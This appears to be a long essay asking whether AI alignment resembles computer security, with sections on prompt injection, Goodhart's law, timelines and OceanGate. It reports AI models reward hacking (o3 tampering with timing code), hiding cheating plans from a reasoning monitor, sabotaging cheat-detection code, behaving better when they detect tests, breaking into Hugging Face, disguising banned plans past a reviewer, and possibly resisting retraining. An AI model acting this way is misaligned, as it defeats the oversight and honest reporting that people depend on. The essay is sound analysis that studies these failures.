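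The main evidence from the laboratories supports the NCSC's view. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the 2025 study, and ten of its twelve defences faced prompt injection. In 2026, researchers were giving more attention to containment. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security. Rules about what agents may access, which apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to AI, came third. Mathematical proofs that a system can't take certain dangerous actions came ninth. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools of this kind.

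Prompt injection hasn't replaced older methods of breaking in. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, which summarizes the agency's November 2026 report, says that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials, and deceiving people.

### Six parallels

In January 2025, Williams-King and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, compared the safety of language models with computer security. They focused mainly on *safety fine-tuning*, the extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests.

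| In AI | In computer security | The lesson they draw |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attacks on memory, such as buffer overflows | Defenders can't win while data can act as commands |
| The search for jailbreaks | The search for zero-days | Defenders lose if attacks cost much less than defences |
| Safety fine-tuning | Attempts to secure internet routing after the fact | Security that comes late leaves gaps |
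| *Reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted | Network operators who announce false routes to attract other people's traffic | Somebody has to verify the results |
| A model that behaves well only during tests | Malicious software that stays quiet when it detects a test machine | Good behaviour in a test may not last |
| Systems whose failure would be catastrophic | NASA's most critical software | Builders need mathematical guarantees |

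The comparison with memory attacks is the strongest, because in both cases the attacker's input gets treated as a command. But nobody has found rules for ordinary English as exact as the ones Rust's compiler enforces. The routing comparison is looser, because an operator who announces a false route is lying, while a model that games its score may only be doing what its training rewarded.

NASA's spending gives an idea of what high reliability costs. Williams-King and colleagues cite about $30 million a year for a program of 400,000 lines, or $75 a line per year. At NASA's rate of 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, the program would have about 4 bugs, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the usual professional rate of 15 to 50 per thousand.

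They predicted that attackers would keep winning until designers found more principled defences, and the study of twelve defences supported this prediction nine months later. They also predicted that people would struggle to control models over the long run and to specify rewards that capture what they want.

### Is machine learning slower than software?

Computer security was about 13 years old when the Orange Book appeared in 1983, and the study of adversarial examples reached the same age in 2026. Ordinary buyers couldn't get a dependable product from either field at that age, so machine learning isn't obviously behind where computer security was.

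Machine learning did have a better start, though. Image researchers agreed on exactly what an attacker may do, attacked one another's work in public and kept a shared scoreboard. Cryptographers benefited from similar habits. But a cipher consists of a few simple operations, while the largest model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 316 million learned parameters, which nobody can check one by one. Cryptographers can also easily add a safety margin by using a longer key, and image researchers have no equally easy way to add one.

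The best software is now much more secure than machine-learning systems. FAR.AI observed in 2023 that most attackers could no longer find a way to take over a major operating system remotely, while machine-learning systems were often "alarmingly easy" to exploit. In 2024, a broker was offering $5 million for an iPhone exploit, while bloggers were publishing lists of working jailbreaks for AI models for free.

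Making models more capable may not solve the problem by itself. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person, but FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent specifically to exploit it, and that opponent won 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Training the opponent took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* guesses that there is a 20 percent chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance of solving it afterwards and a 35 percent chance of never solving it. The bar is low, because the problem would count as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

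## Does AI alignment face an adversary?

These attackers are all people, or programs that people built, and they act on a model from outside. Alignment is mostly a different job, in which developers choose examples and a way of scoring answers, train a model on them, and hope it ends up with the aims they intended. Nobody else has to take part, so it isn't obvious who the adversary would be.

AI alignment has three possible adversaries. The first is outsiders who attack a finished model, and nobody disputes that they exist. The second is the training process, which may raise a model's score in ways its developers never intended. The third is the model itself, if it comes to have aims that conflict with its developers'. Disputes over whether alignment resembles security are nearly always about the second and third, and people often misunderstand each other because some mean the training process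 and others mean the model.

### Selection without an enemy

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a well-known case that AI alignment resembles computer security. The paper is a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The professional begins by pointing out that someone who understands a system may find a bad input that random traffic would never hit.

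But the professional corrects the philanthropist's conclusion that the trouble is a clever opponent, saying that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into states its designer never imagined, whether or not anybody means harm. If that is right, training an AI can cause the same trouble as an intruder.

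Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI does whatever maximises the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that its creators would control this number and use it to teach the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would score higher by seizing the channel. This would not be a malfunction, because it follows from the formal design.

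Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, suggested that a machine rewarded for compressing what it perceives would take up science and art. Both reveal patterns that make data easier to compress. But the machine could earn far more reward by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. Each stream would look random until the key was revealed, and could then be compressed to almost nothing. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber, who valued science and art, probably didn't search very hard for something that would score higher.

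### Paranoia and the security mindset

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into an easier half and a harder one. The easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block them. Bruce Schneier gave two examples of the imagination this requires. A company that sold ant farms would mail live ants to whatever address the customer wrote on a card, and Schneier noticed that a customer could have ants sent to anybody. When he heard of SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

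The harder half is to distrust one's own assumptions. Suppose a programmer has to protect a file of passwords. Out of ordinary paranoia, she hides the file in a special part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere, or perhaps uses seven keys hidden in seven places. But an intruder who can read the disk directly can probably get all seven, so they are nothing like seven independent obstacles. A better solution is to store only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer scrambles it and compares the result with the stored hash, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

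Extra machinery can make a system less secure. According to Arbital, the designers of the German Enigma machine added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels for a second scrambling. As a side effect, no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

Yudkowsky applied the harder half to AI when somebody told him that a system was unlikely to improve dramatically overnight. He answered that the developers shouldn't have to guess. They could make the system stop after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. If this worked, it would be safe however fast the system improved. For the same reason, he prefers a list of what the system may do to a list of what it may not. *Security Mindset*, an essay on alignment by a security practitioner, illustrates the problem with the second kind of list. The author attacked the same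 flaw in a client's website every year, and each time the client had added a more complicated filter for the previous attack instead of repairing the flaw.

His most general rule is never to run a search that will hurt you if it finds something. Arbital turns this into a test of whether the AI would harm people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its developers are relying on its weakness to keep people safe, and they should build a different AI.

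Arbital illustrates the danger of relying on walls with the story of a builder who protects a secret 20-character password. He proves that his program only answers "Yep" or "Nope", and puts the machine in a fortress with twelve locks. But the program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to fail. If the password uses 26 letters, trying every combination would take about 2 × 10²⁸ guesses. An attacker who times the replies needs at most 20 × 26 = 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise in the timing.

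Human experts know about this attack and can prevent it. Arbital argues that they probably couldn't anticipate every such attack by a mind as far above them as they are above mice, so the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. Ordinary security has no close counterpart to this, since a bank can't choose what burglars want. This is probably the biggest difference between the two fields, and it favours alignment.

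### "A Cursed Problem"

Yudkowsky returned to the comparison with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about *superintelligence*, or AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on its website, defines aligning a superintelligence as reliably getting useful work from it without causing a catastrophe. Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", argues that this is extraordinarily difficult by comparing it with three kinds of engineering. *IABIED Book Review* explains what each comparison contributes.

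| Field | What makes it hard | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Space probes | Space differs from the test laboratory, and engineers often can't repair a probe after launch | Developers can test a method only on AI that is too weak to take over |
| Nuclear reactors | Reactions can outrun the operators and feed on themselves, and the margin for error is narrow | AI may act faster than people can respond, and may improve itself |
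| Computer security | An intelligent opponent looks for every odd case | The opponent may be the AI |

Of the fields the chapter compares to AI alignment, only computer security has an adversary. Space probes and nuclear reactors face natural hazards, so much of the chapter's argument would hold even if no AI ever worked against its developers.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the central difficulty "the gap between before and after" in a passage quoted in Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but that after the gap it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Security engineers rarely work under that condition. Mozilla, for example, could patch hundreds of old flaws in Firefox because the browser and its users were still there.

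Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, considers the obvious solution of detecting misalignment early and switching the system off. The detector would have to work the first time it mattered. He is a little torn, because some scheme like this should add safety, but he wouldn't want to rely on it when the stakes are that high.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that the gap is so sharp. If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can use one to help align the next, and methods that worked before may keep working. He also distrusts the comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, while today's AI descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Each analogy has some truth to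 it, and I don't see how more analogies could settle the matter.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, thinks security is the wrong model for training. A security measure that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt. A training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time would not lose effectiveness this way, because *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts the AI's settings during training, doesn't think about how to defeat it.

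Pope accepts that users attack deployed models, but he points out that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. He also thinks perfect robustness is too much to ask. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person do something terrible, and we don't conclude that nobody is decent. In his view, we should judge a person or an AI by whether they steer towards such situations or away from them. He agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but argues that this possible future opponent can't interfere with the work to prevent its creation.

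He adds that machine learning is more forgiving than the fields Yudkowsky compares it with. Engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping parts of a rocket destroys it.

The 99 percent figure needs some care. If developers train 100 models and each has an independent 1 percent chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least one does is

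1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If a single failure could be fatal, a 99 percent success rate is nowhere near enough. But this is the kind of risk a natural hazard poses, and engineers can reduce it by improving the method without anything undoing their work. Pope seems to be right about this.

### What a search does with a false assumption

One reply is that, although training isn't hostile, developers choose the examples and how the model is scored, and those choices determine whether the finished model is an adversary. If most choices lead to the wrong aims, developers need the security mindset while they are choosing, before an adversary exists. Pope and his critics disagree mainly about how many choices lead to the wrong aims.

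A small experiment from 2022 shows how an AI can learn the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in a video game called CoinRun, but they always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved it, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. During training, running to the end had earned the same reward as seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random during training helps. *IABIED Book Review* notes that a more capable AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist such retraining, because the change would make it worse at achieving its current goal.

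In a discussion below the Arbital entry, a commenter separated two problems that Yudkowsky tends to treat together. The first is that developers optimise a system for X and regret getting X. The second is that they optimise for X and get a system that pursues Y. The commenter thought most serious people would accept both as real, but saw no argument that the second resembles a security problem. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y might pretend to pursue X. Checking it would be like checking a program after fixing every known hole, without knowing which ones remain.

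Another reply, from discussions on the forum LessWrong, doesn't need a deceptive model. Any safety plan rests on assumptions, for example that inspectors will notice bad behaviour. No amount of intelligence can break a true assumption, but a more capable learner is more likely to find what a false one permits, because it learns by finding out what works. Suppose developers reward an AI for fast programs and penalise it for security flaws that they detect. Once it writes a flaw they can't detect, it gets the full reward, and training reinforces whatever produced the flaw. At that point the developers would be safer with a weaker AI, which suggests that they are in an adversarial position.

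Training does adapt to the defence in this example. The inspectors remove the flaws they can see and leave the others, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. Gradient descent also searches better than mutation, because it calculates which small changes will raise the score. But it doesn't plan, and it can't study the inspectors to target the flaws they miss. The argument shows that false assumptions do more harm as AI improves, but not that developers are making many of them.

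The same Arbital commenter preferred to look first for practical methods that might work, and to apply the security mindset once the options were clearer. The commenter guessed that this would have been sensible in the early days of cryptography too. The Needham-Schroeder protocol fits that guess because it gave people something definite to attack and repair, although its flaw went undetected for 17 years.

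### Working the first time

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar worry from ordinary engineering. He researches AI safety, and he used to work at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged the field to adopt other professions' safety practices and write detailed specifications. Byrnes lists what his colleagues needed before they trusted a device:

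- They knew exactly what it should do in every situation that mattered.
- They knew the conditions it would meet, including any adversaries.
- They understood how it worked well enough to predict its performance from its parts.
- They compared those predictions with measurements from many tests, so that a mismatch would reveal something they had missed.

The probe's instrument worked on its first real trial, although nobody could test it inside the sun's atmosphere beforehand. The difficulty for AI begins with the first item. Byrnes imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a top human, that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a cloud-computing business, because the business didn't exist. An AI that could invent such a business would be valuable because it could do work nobody had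 thought of yet, and nobody could specify that work in advance.

Byrnes thinks that if developers specified only what an AI must not do, a capable AI would find loopholes in the letter of any such list. If they could get it to follow the spirit, they wouldn't need a long list. Yet he calls the engineers' practices the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in a new environment. He hopes researchers can eventually apply them to an AI's motives instead of its individual actions, but says he doesn't know how.

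A commenter on the essay suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to perfecting a car on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be 99.99 percent reliable there and still crash when somebody drives it fast in cold rain. Gradual progress doesn't remove the problem either. If people fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as powerful and working upwards doesn't help.

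Another commenter was more hopeful, because a data centre would run many copies of an AI. If 99.9 percent of them behave well, people could build a reliable system out of unreliable parts, as they do with institutions. This depends on the copies failing independently, but copies of the same model probably share their faults, and those that misbehave might cooperate.

Byrnes's argument would still apply if every AI were indifferent rather than hostile, though an AI that looks for loopholes makes the problem he describes worse.

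### Goodhart's law with numbers

Goodhart's law helps to show when optimising a flawed score is merely wasteful and when it is dangerous. Suppose a developer generates n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = true value + error

Suppose true value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 10 candidates, the winner's score averages about 2.18, half from true value and half from error. With 1,000 candidates, each half averages about 2.29. The split is even because the score is the sum of two quantities with the same distribution. Half of the apparent gain is therefore error, but true value still rises, so the developer does better by choosing from more candidates.

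The result changes completely if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, a pattern statisticians call a *heavy tail*. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x, for any x above 1. Then half of the errors are below 2, but one in a thousand is above 1,000.

| Candidates | Winner's average true value, bell-curve error | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed error | Winner's typical error, heavy-tailed |
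|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | about 0.2 | about 15 |
| 100 | 1.77 | about 0.02 | about 145 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | about 0.002 | about 1,440 |

With 1,000 candidates, the largest error usually exceeds the next largest by hundreds, while true values rarely differ by more than 7, so the candidate with the largest error almost always wins. Since error is unrelated to true value here, the winner is on average hardly better than a candidate picked at random. Selecting from a few candidates improves true value slightly, but selecting from more removes that gain.

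Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 for a common way of training chatbots. Developers reward a model for answers that a second, imperfect model rates highly, and penalise it for straying too far from its original behaviour. If the rating errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful, but if the tails are heavy, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. They measured some real rating models and found errors consistent with light tails, which favours Pope's side, but warned that future sources of reward might differ.

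AIXI's reward channel is an extreme heavy-tailed case, because one unusual action, unrelated to the intended task, raises the score enormously. So whether training behaves like an adversary may depend more on how far the score can diverge from the intended task than on the training itself.

### Models that game their tests

Many tests of AI programmers grade each attempt only as pass or fail, so no single scoring error can be enormous. Cheating can still dominate training when honest success is rare, because training rewards every pass equally. Suppose one attempt in a hundred passes by cheating. If half of all attempts solve the task honestly, about 2 percent of the passes are cheats. If only one attempt in a thousand solves it honestly, about 91 percent of the passes are cheats.

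This kind of reward hacking is now common. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no, so a model that can identify what people want evidently won't always do it.

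METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. In June 2026, METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was scored, and considered none of them robust. Engineers need a better measure to predict failure rates, because the scoring choice can change the result substantially. If a hypothetical model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30, its success rate is 70 percent when cheats count as successes, 40 percent when they count as failures, and 57 percent when testers leave them out.

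These results are good evidence that training finds errors in a score. It can also get around a defence, as Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025. They used a second model to read a model's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. When they penalised the flagged plans during training, the model often went on cheating but stopped writing its plans down. The training process was an adversary by the definition used here, even though it had no intentions, nobody was attacking the monitor, and nobody had told the model to hide anything.

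The evidence that the model itself is an adversary is weaker. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that special training cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and it behaved better when it made such remarks. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. This *evaluation awareness* makes good test results harder to trust, but it doesn't show that a model has hostile aims, since people without hostile aims also behave better when they know they are being watched.

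An Anthropic experiment from the same year shows how a flawed score can produce something closer to a real opponent. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12 percent of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour.

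In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR reviewed the incident and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. That motive fits reward hacking better than a wish to escape or do harm. But a capable enough agent seeking a high score can still be an adversary to whoever owns the computer it breaks into.

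### What ordinary good behaviour is worth

Language models do roughly what people ask most of the time, and *IABIED Book Review* collects several arguments that build on this. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of moral judgements, and GPT-4's judgements already agreed well with common sense. Some researchers also think human values are a natural way to summarise human behaviour, so any good learner will tend to pick them up. A commenter on Byrnes's essay added that AI companies already write long specifications of how their models should behave, and that this works tolerably well for current chatbots.

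This counts against the simplest form of the analogy. An intruder who gets into a network looks for further weaknesses, but a chatbot in an ordinary conversation doesn't usually steer towards inputs that would make it misbehave. Millions of people would have noticed if it did. In Pope's terms, current models mostly navigate away from their breaking points unless a user pushes them there.

It is weaker evidence about future models. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, and they would expect a weak model to behave well in familiar settings whatever its aims. But if good behaviour can never count against their view, the view is unfalsifiable, the fault Popper complained of. Critics quoted in *IABIED Book Review* make this charge and compare the book's methods to theology. The reviewer still finds the book's case somewhat more convincing than the objections, but is not sure.

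Researchers can more easily test the claim by looking at how models behave when cheating would benefit them and nothing indicates that anyone is checking. If misbehaviour under those conditions becomes rarer as models grow more capable, that would support Pope's account. If it becomes rarer only in tests that the models recognise as tests, developers will have reason to treat the models themselves as adversaries.

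## How long would alignment take to mature if it resembles security?

Capable engineers have worked on bridges, ciphers and operating systems for decades, with very different results. Alignment could follow any of these histories, and the time it takes to mature could vary by decades depending on which one it follows.

### Bridges, ciphers or operating systems

Bridge engineers slowly learned about a hazard that stayed the same. Commercial aviation matured in much the same way, and slowly, even though everyone wanted safe flights. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then also working at OpenAI, notes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, which means they halved about every seven and a half years. Airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights.

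Alignment could follow this pattern if its failures were survivable and developers learned lessons from them that still applied to later models. Some failures seem to be like this. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked systems outside the exercise. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Bridge inspectors learned from the Mianus collapse in a similar way. Unlike steel, though, models change every few months as developers replace them, so a lesson about one may not hold for its successor. Alignment also lacks a simple outcome to count, such as whether an aircraft lands safely. Barak points out that a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

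Cryptographers start from an exact statement of what an attacker may do and what counts as a break, then attack one another's designs for years. Alignment researchers have parts of this. There are public benchmarks for deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), and anybody can attack a model whose developer publishes it. But nobody can state exactly what it means for a model to pursue the intended aims, and developers have no safety margin that they can widen as easily as cryptographers can lengthen a cipher's key. Westover (2026) adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

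Securing an operating system never ends, because each release adds functions that attackers can try to exploit. Alignment is already in the same position, because developers keep giving models new abilities and every new ability needs new safety work.

A field can follow more than one pattern at once. Memory flaws have become rare in new Android code even though nobody will ever finish securing Android. Similarly, developers might make sycophancy rare long before anyone can say that alignment as a whole is solved.

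### Counting years and people

The parts of security that matured took between 30 and 43 years. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, an early technical study of the alignment problem, in 2001. If alignment takes as long, counting from that year, it would mature between 2031 and 2044. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when language models became the main thing to align, it would mature between 2052 and 2065. Even the later dates may be too early, because they are based only on the parts of security that matured.

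Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of years matters less than the number of attempts. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on their book's website, they write that humanity would probably solve alignment for artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a hundred years and unlimited retries. They expect people to settle on the wrong answer if given three hundred years but no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

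Their evidence is the history of astronomy. By the year 500, scholars had agreed that the sun goes round the earth, and they held that view for more than a thousand years, until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. They argue that scientists often converge on an error and keep to it until the evidence against it is overwhelming, and that with superintelligence this evidence would be a disaster that nobody survived.

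The example of astronomy before Galileo supports the claim that time alone isn't enough for a field to mature, but those astronomers couldn't experiment on planets. Alignment researchers can deliberately train a model badly and study the result thousands of times. Whether this counts as retrying depends on how much they can learn about stronger models from weaker ones.

Other people estimate the amount of work instead of the number of years. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. Its labels run from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP, to impossible. (P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Early in 2026, someone who had followed the alignment field since 2009 tried to assign numbers to the scale, using estimates that chatbots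 had researched.

| Task | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | About 1900 to 1972 |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 so far | Since 1971 |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | Since 2001 |

The middle estimate of the work done on alignment is about 10,000 person-years. Steam-engine safety had received that much work by the 1880s and was close to done, which few alignment researchers would say of their own field. Rocketry had received that much by around 1950, when American engineers were still learning from captured German V-2s and a moon landing seemed generations away. Alignment looked further along than rocketry did then, so the comparison placed it between the steam engine and Apollo in total work required. The resulting guess was that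 10 to 20 percent of the work was finished.

If the 10,000 person-years done so far are 10 to 20 percent of the total, between 40,000 and 90,000 remain. With 2,000 people working full time, an illustrative round number, the rest would take 20 to 45 years. If that workforce grew by 25 percent a year, it would take 8 to 11. But these estimates are uncertain. Across the whole range in the table, the remaining work could be anywhere from about 14,000 to 243,000 person-years, and the guess that 10 to 20 percent is finished rests on one person's impression. When both chatbots searched widely for sources, ChatGPT's estimates of the work done so far were also higher than Claude's, for no clear reason.

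P versus NP shows how this method could mislead. Mathematicians have spent less effort on it than engineers spent on steam boilers, and it remains unsolved after 55 years, apparently because it needs an idea that nobody has had. Hiring more people doesn't reliably produce such an idea. If alignment needs one too, much of the work so far may not have brought a solution any closer. The person who made the comparison doubted that it needs one, since most safety work consists of adding precautions and fixing odd cases until a system is safe enough.

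### What AI researchers can speed up

AI may supply many of the missing person-years. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked in April whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they already help the people who build more capable models. In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave the most detailed answer so far. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks, and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train each one out of a small model. Five agents worked on a failure in parallel:

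1. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research and chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected it if it used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could use it.

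The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, raising a score from 0.40 to 0.85 closes 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it did well on the others.

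The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, not counting the chips. The study paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours of one person's time.

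Twenty-eight of those researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic cites deception as an example, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20 percent. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage because it uses the best of their more than 150 attempts but the average human proposal. According to the same announcement, the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

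The check for whether training had damaged the models' other abilities was also weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the test was too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 align a more capable model, which is closer to what AI companies may eventually want. The model was an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised its alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That is impressively fast, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the same automated audit that produced the score, so the 65 percent may overstate how well aligned the model became.

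A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of those cases, the agent retested a model it had already trained, looking for a higher score by chance. In others, it disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

So AI can greatly speed up work on failures that people already know how to measure. Its effect on the whole timetable depends on the steps it can't hurry. Computer engineers use a formula for this called Amdahl's law. If a share s of a task can't go any faster, and AI makes the rest k times as fast, a task of 30 years takes

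30 × (s + (1 − s)/k) years

| Share that AI can't speed up | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 5% | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 8.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years |

Once AI is fast enough, nearly all the remaining time comes from slow steps, such as long experiments. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days. A team that tests ideas one after another can run about 17,500 half-hour trials in a year, but only about 120 three-day trials. Running trials in parallel helps, except where each new idea depends on the last result. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which gets feedback sooner.

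People and institutions can be slower still. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of scrambling data. Researchers knew of weaknesses in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. He doubts that an AI scientist will rescue alignment in time, because he expects no gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the wide use of powerful AI agents. He also thinks safety needs many layers of protection, some of which people must build beforehand. For instance, a faster way to find software flaws is of little use if nobody has a secure way to deliver patches. A commenter on his post objected that an AI scientist could supply many insights as easily as one. Those insights would help with the research, but someone would still have to put them into practice.

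The hardest step to shorten may be the wait for the systems themselves. Nobody can study how a superhuman model behaves until one exists, however many agents are available to study it. AI did speed up review in cryptography, where Claude Mythos Preview broke HAWK in 60 hours after two years of human review, but it had HAWK's full design to study.

### Failures that nobody survives

Computer security learned much of what it knows from break-ins that its victims survived. Yudkowsky and Soares say people can't learn about superintelligence this way, and that warning signs won't make up for that. On their book's website, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI companies with OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in its submersible *Titan*.

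OceanGate fitted the carbon-fibre hull of *Titan* with sensors and told critics that they would give early warning of a failure. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring wasn't enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. *Titan* imploded on a dive in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

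OceanGate measured the right thing but had no theory for working out which reading meant it should stop diving. AI developers have a similar problem. Models have sometimes tried to kill their operators in laboratory experiments, and researchers can't tell how much of this was strategy and how much was role-play. Engineers could examine the wreck of *Titan*, which has made other crews safer, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a superintelligence fails, nobody will be left to examine the failure.

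On this view, even an easy problem can be deadly if nobody thinks of it. Early steam pumps didn't move, so they didn't need brakes. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he reportedly left out the brakes and drove it into a wall. Brakes were easy to add, but people who had only worked with pumps had no reason to think of them. A developer could overlook something equally simple in the first superhuman AI.

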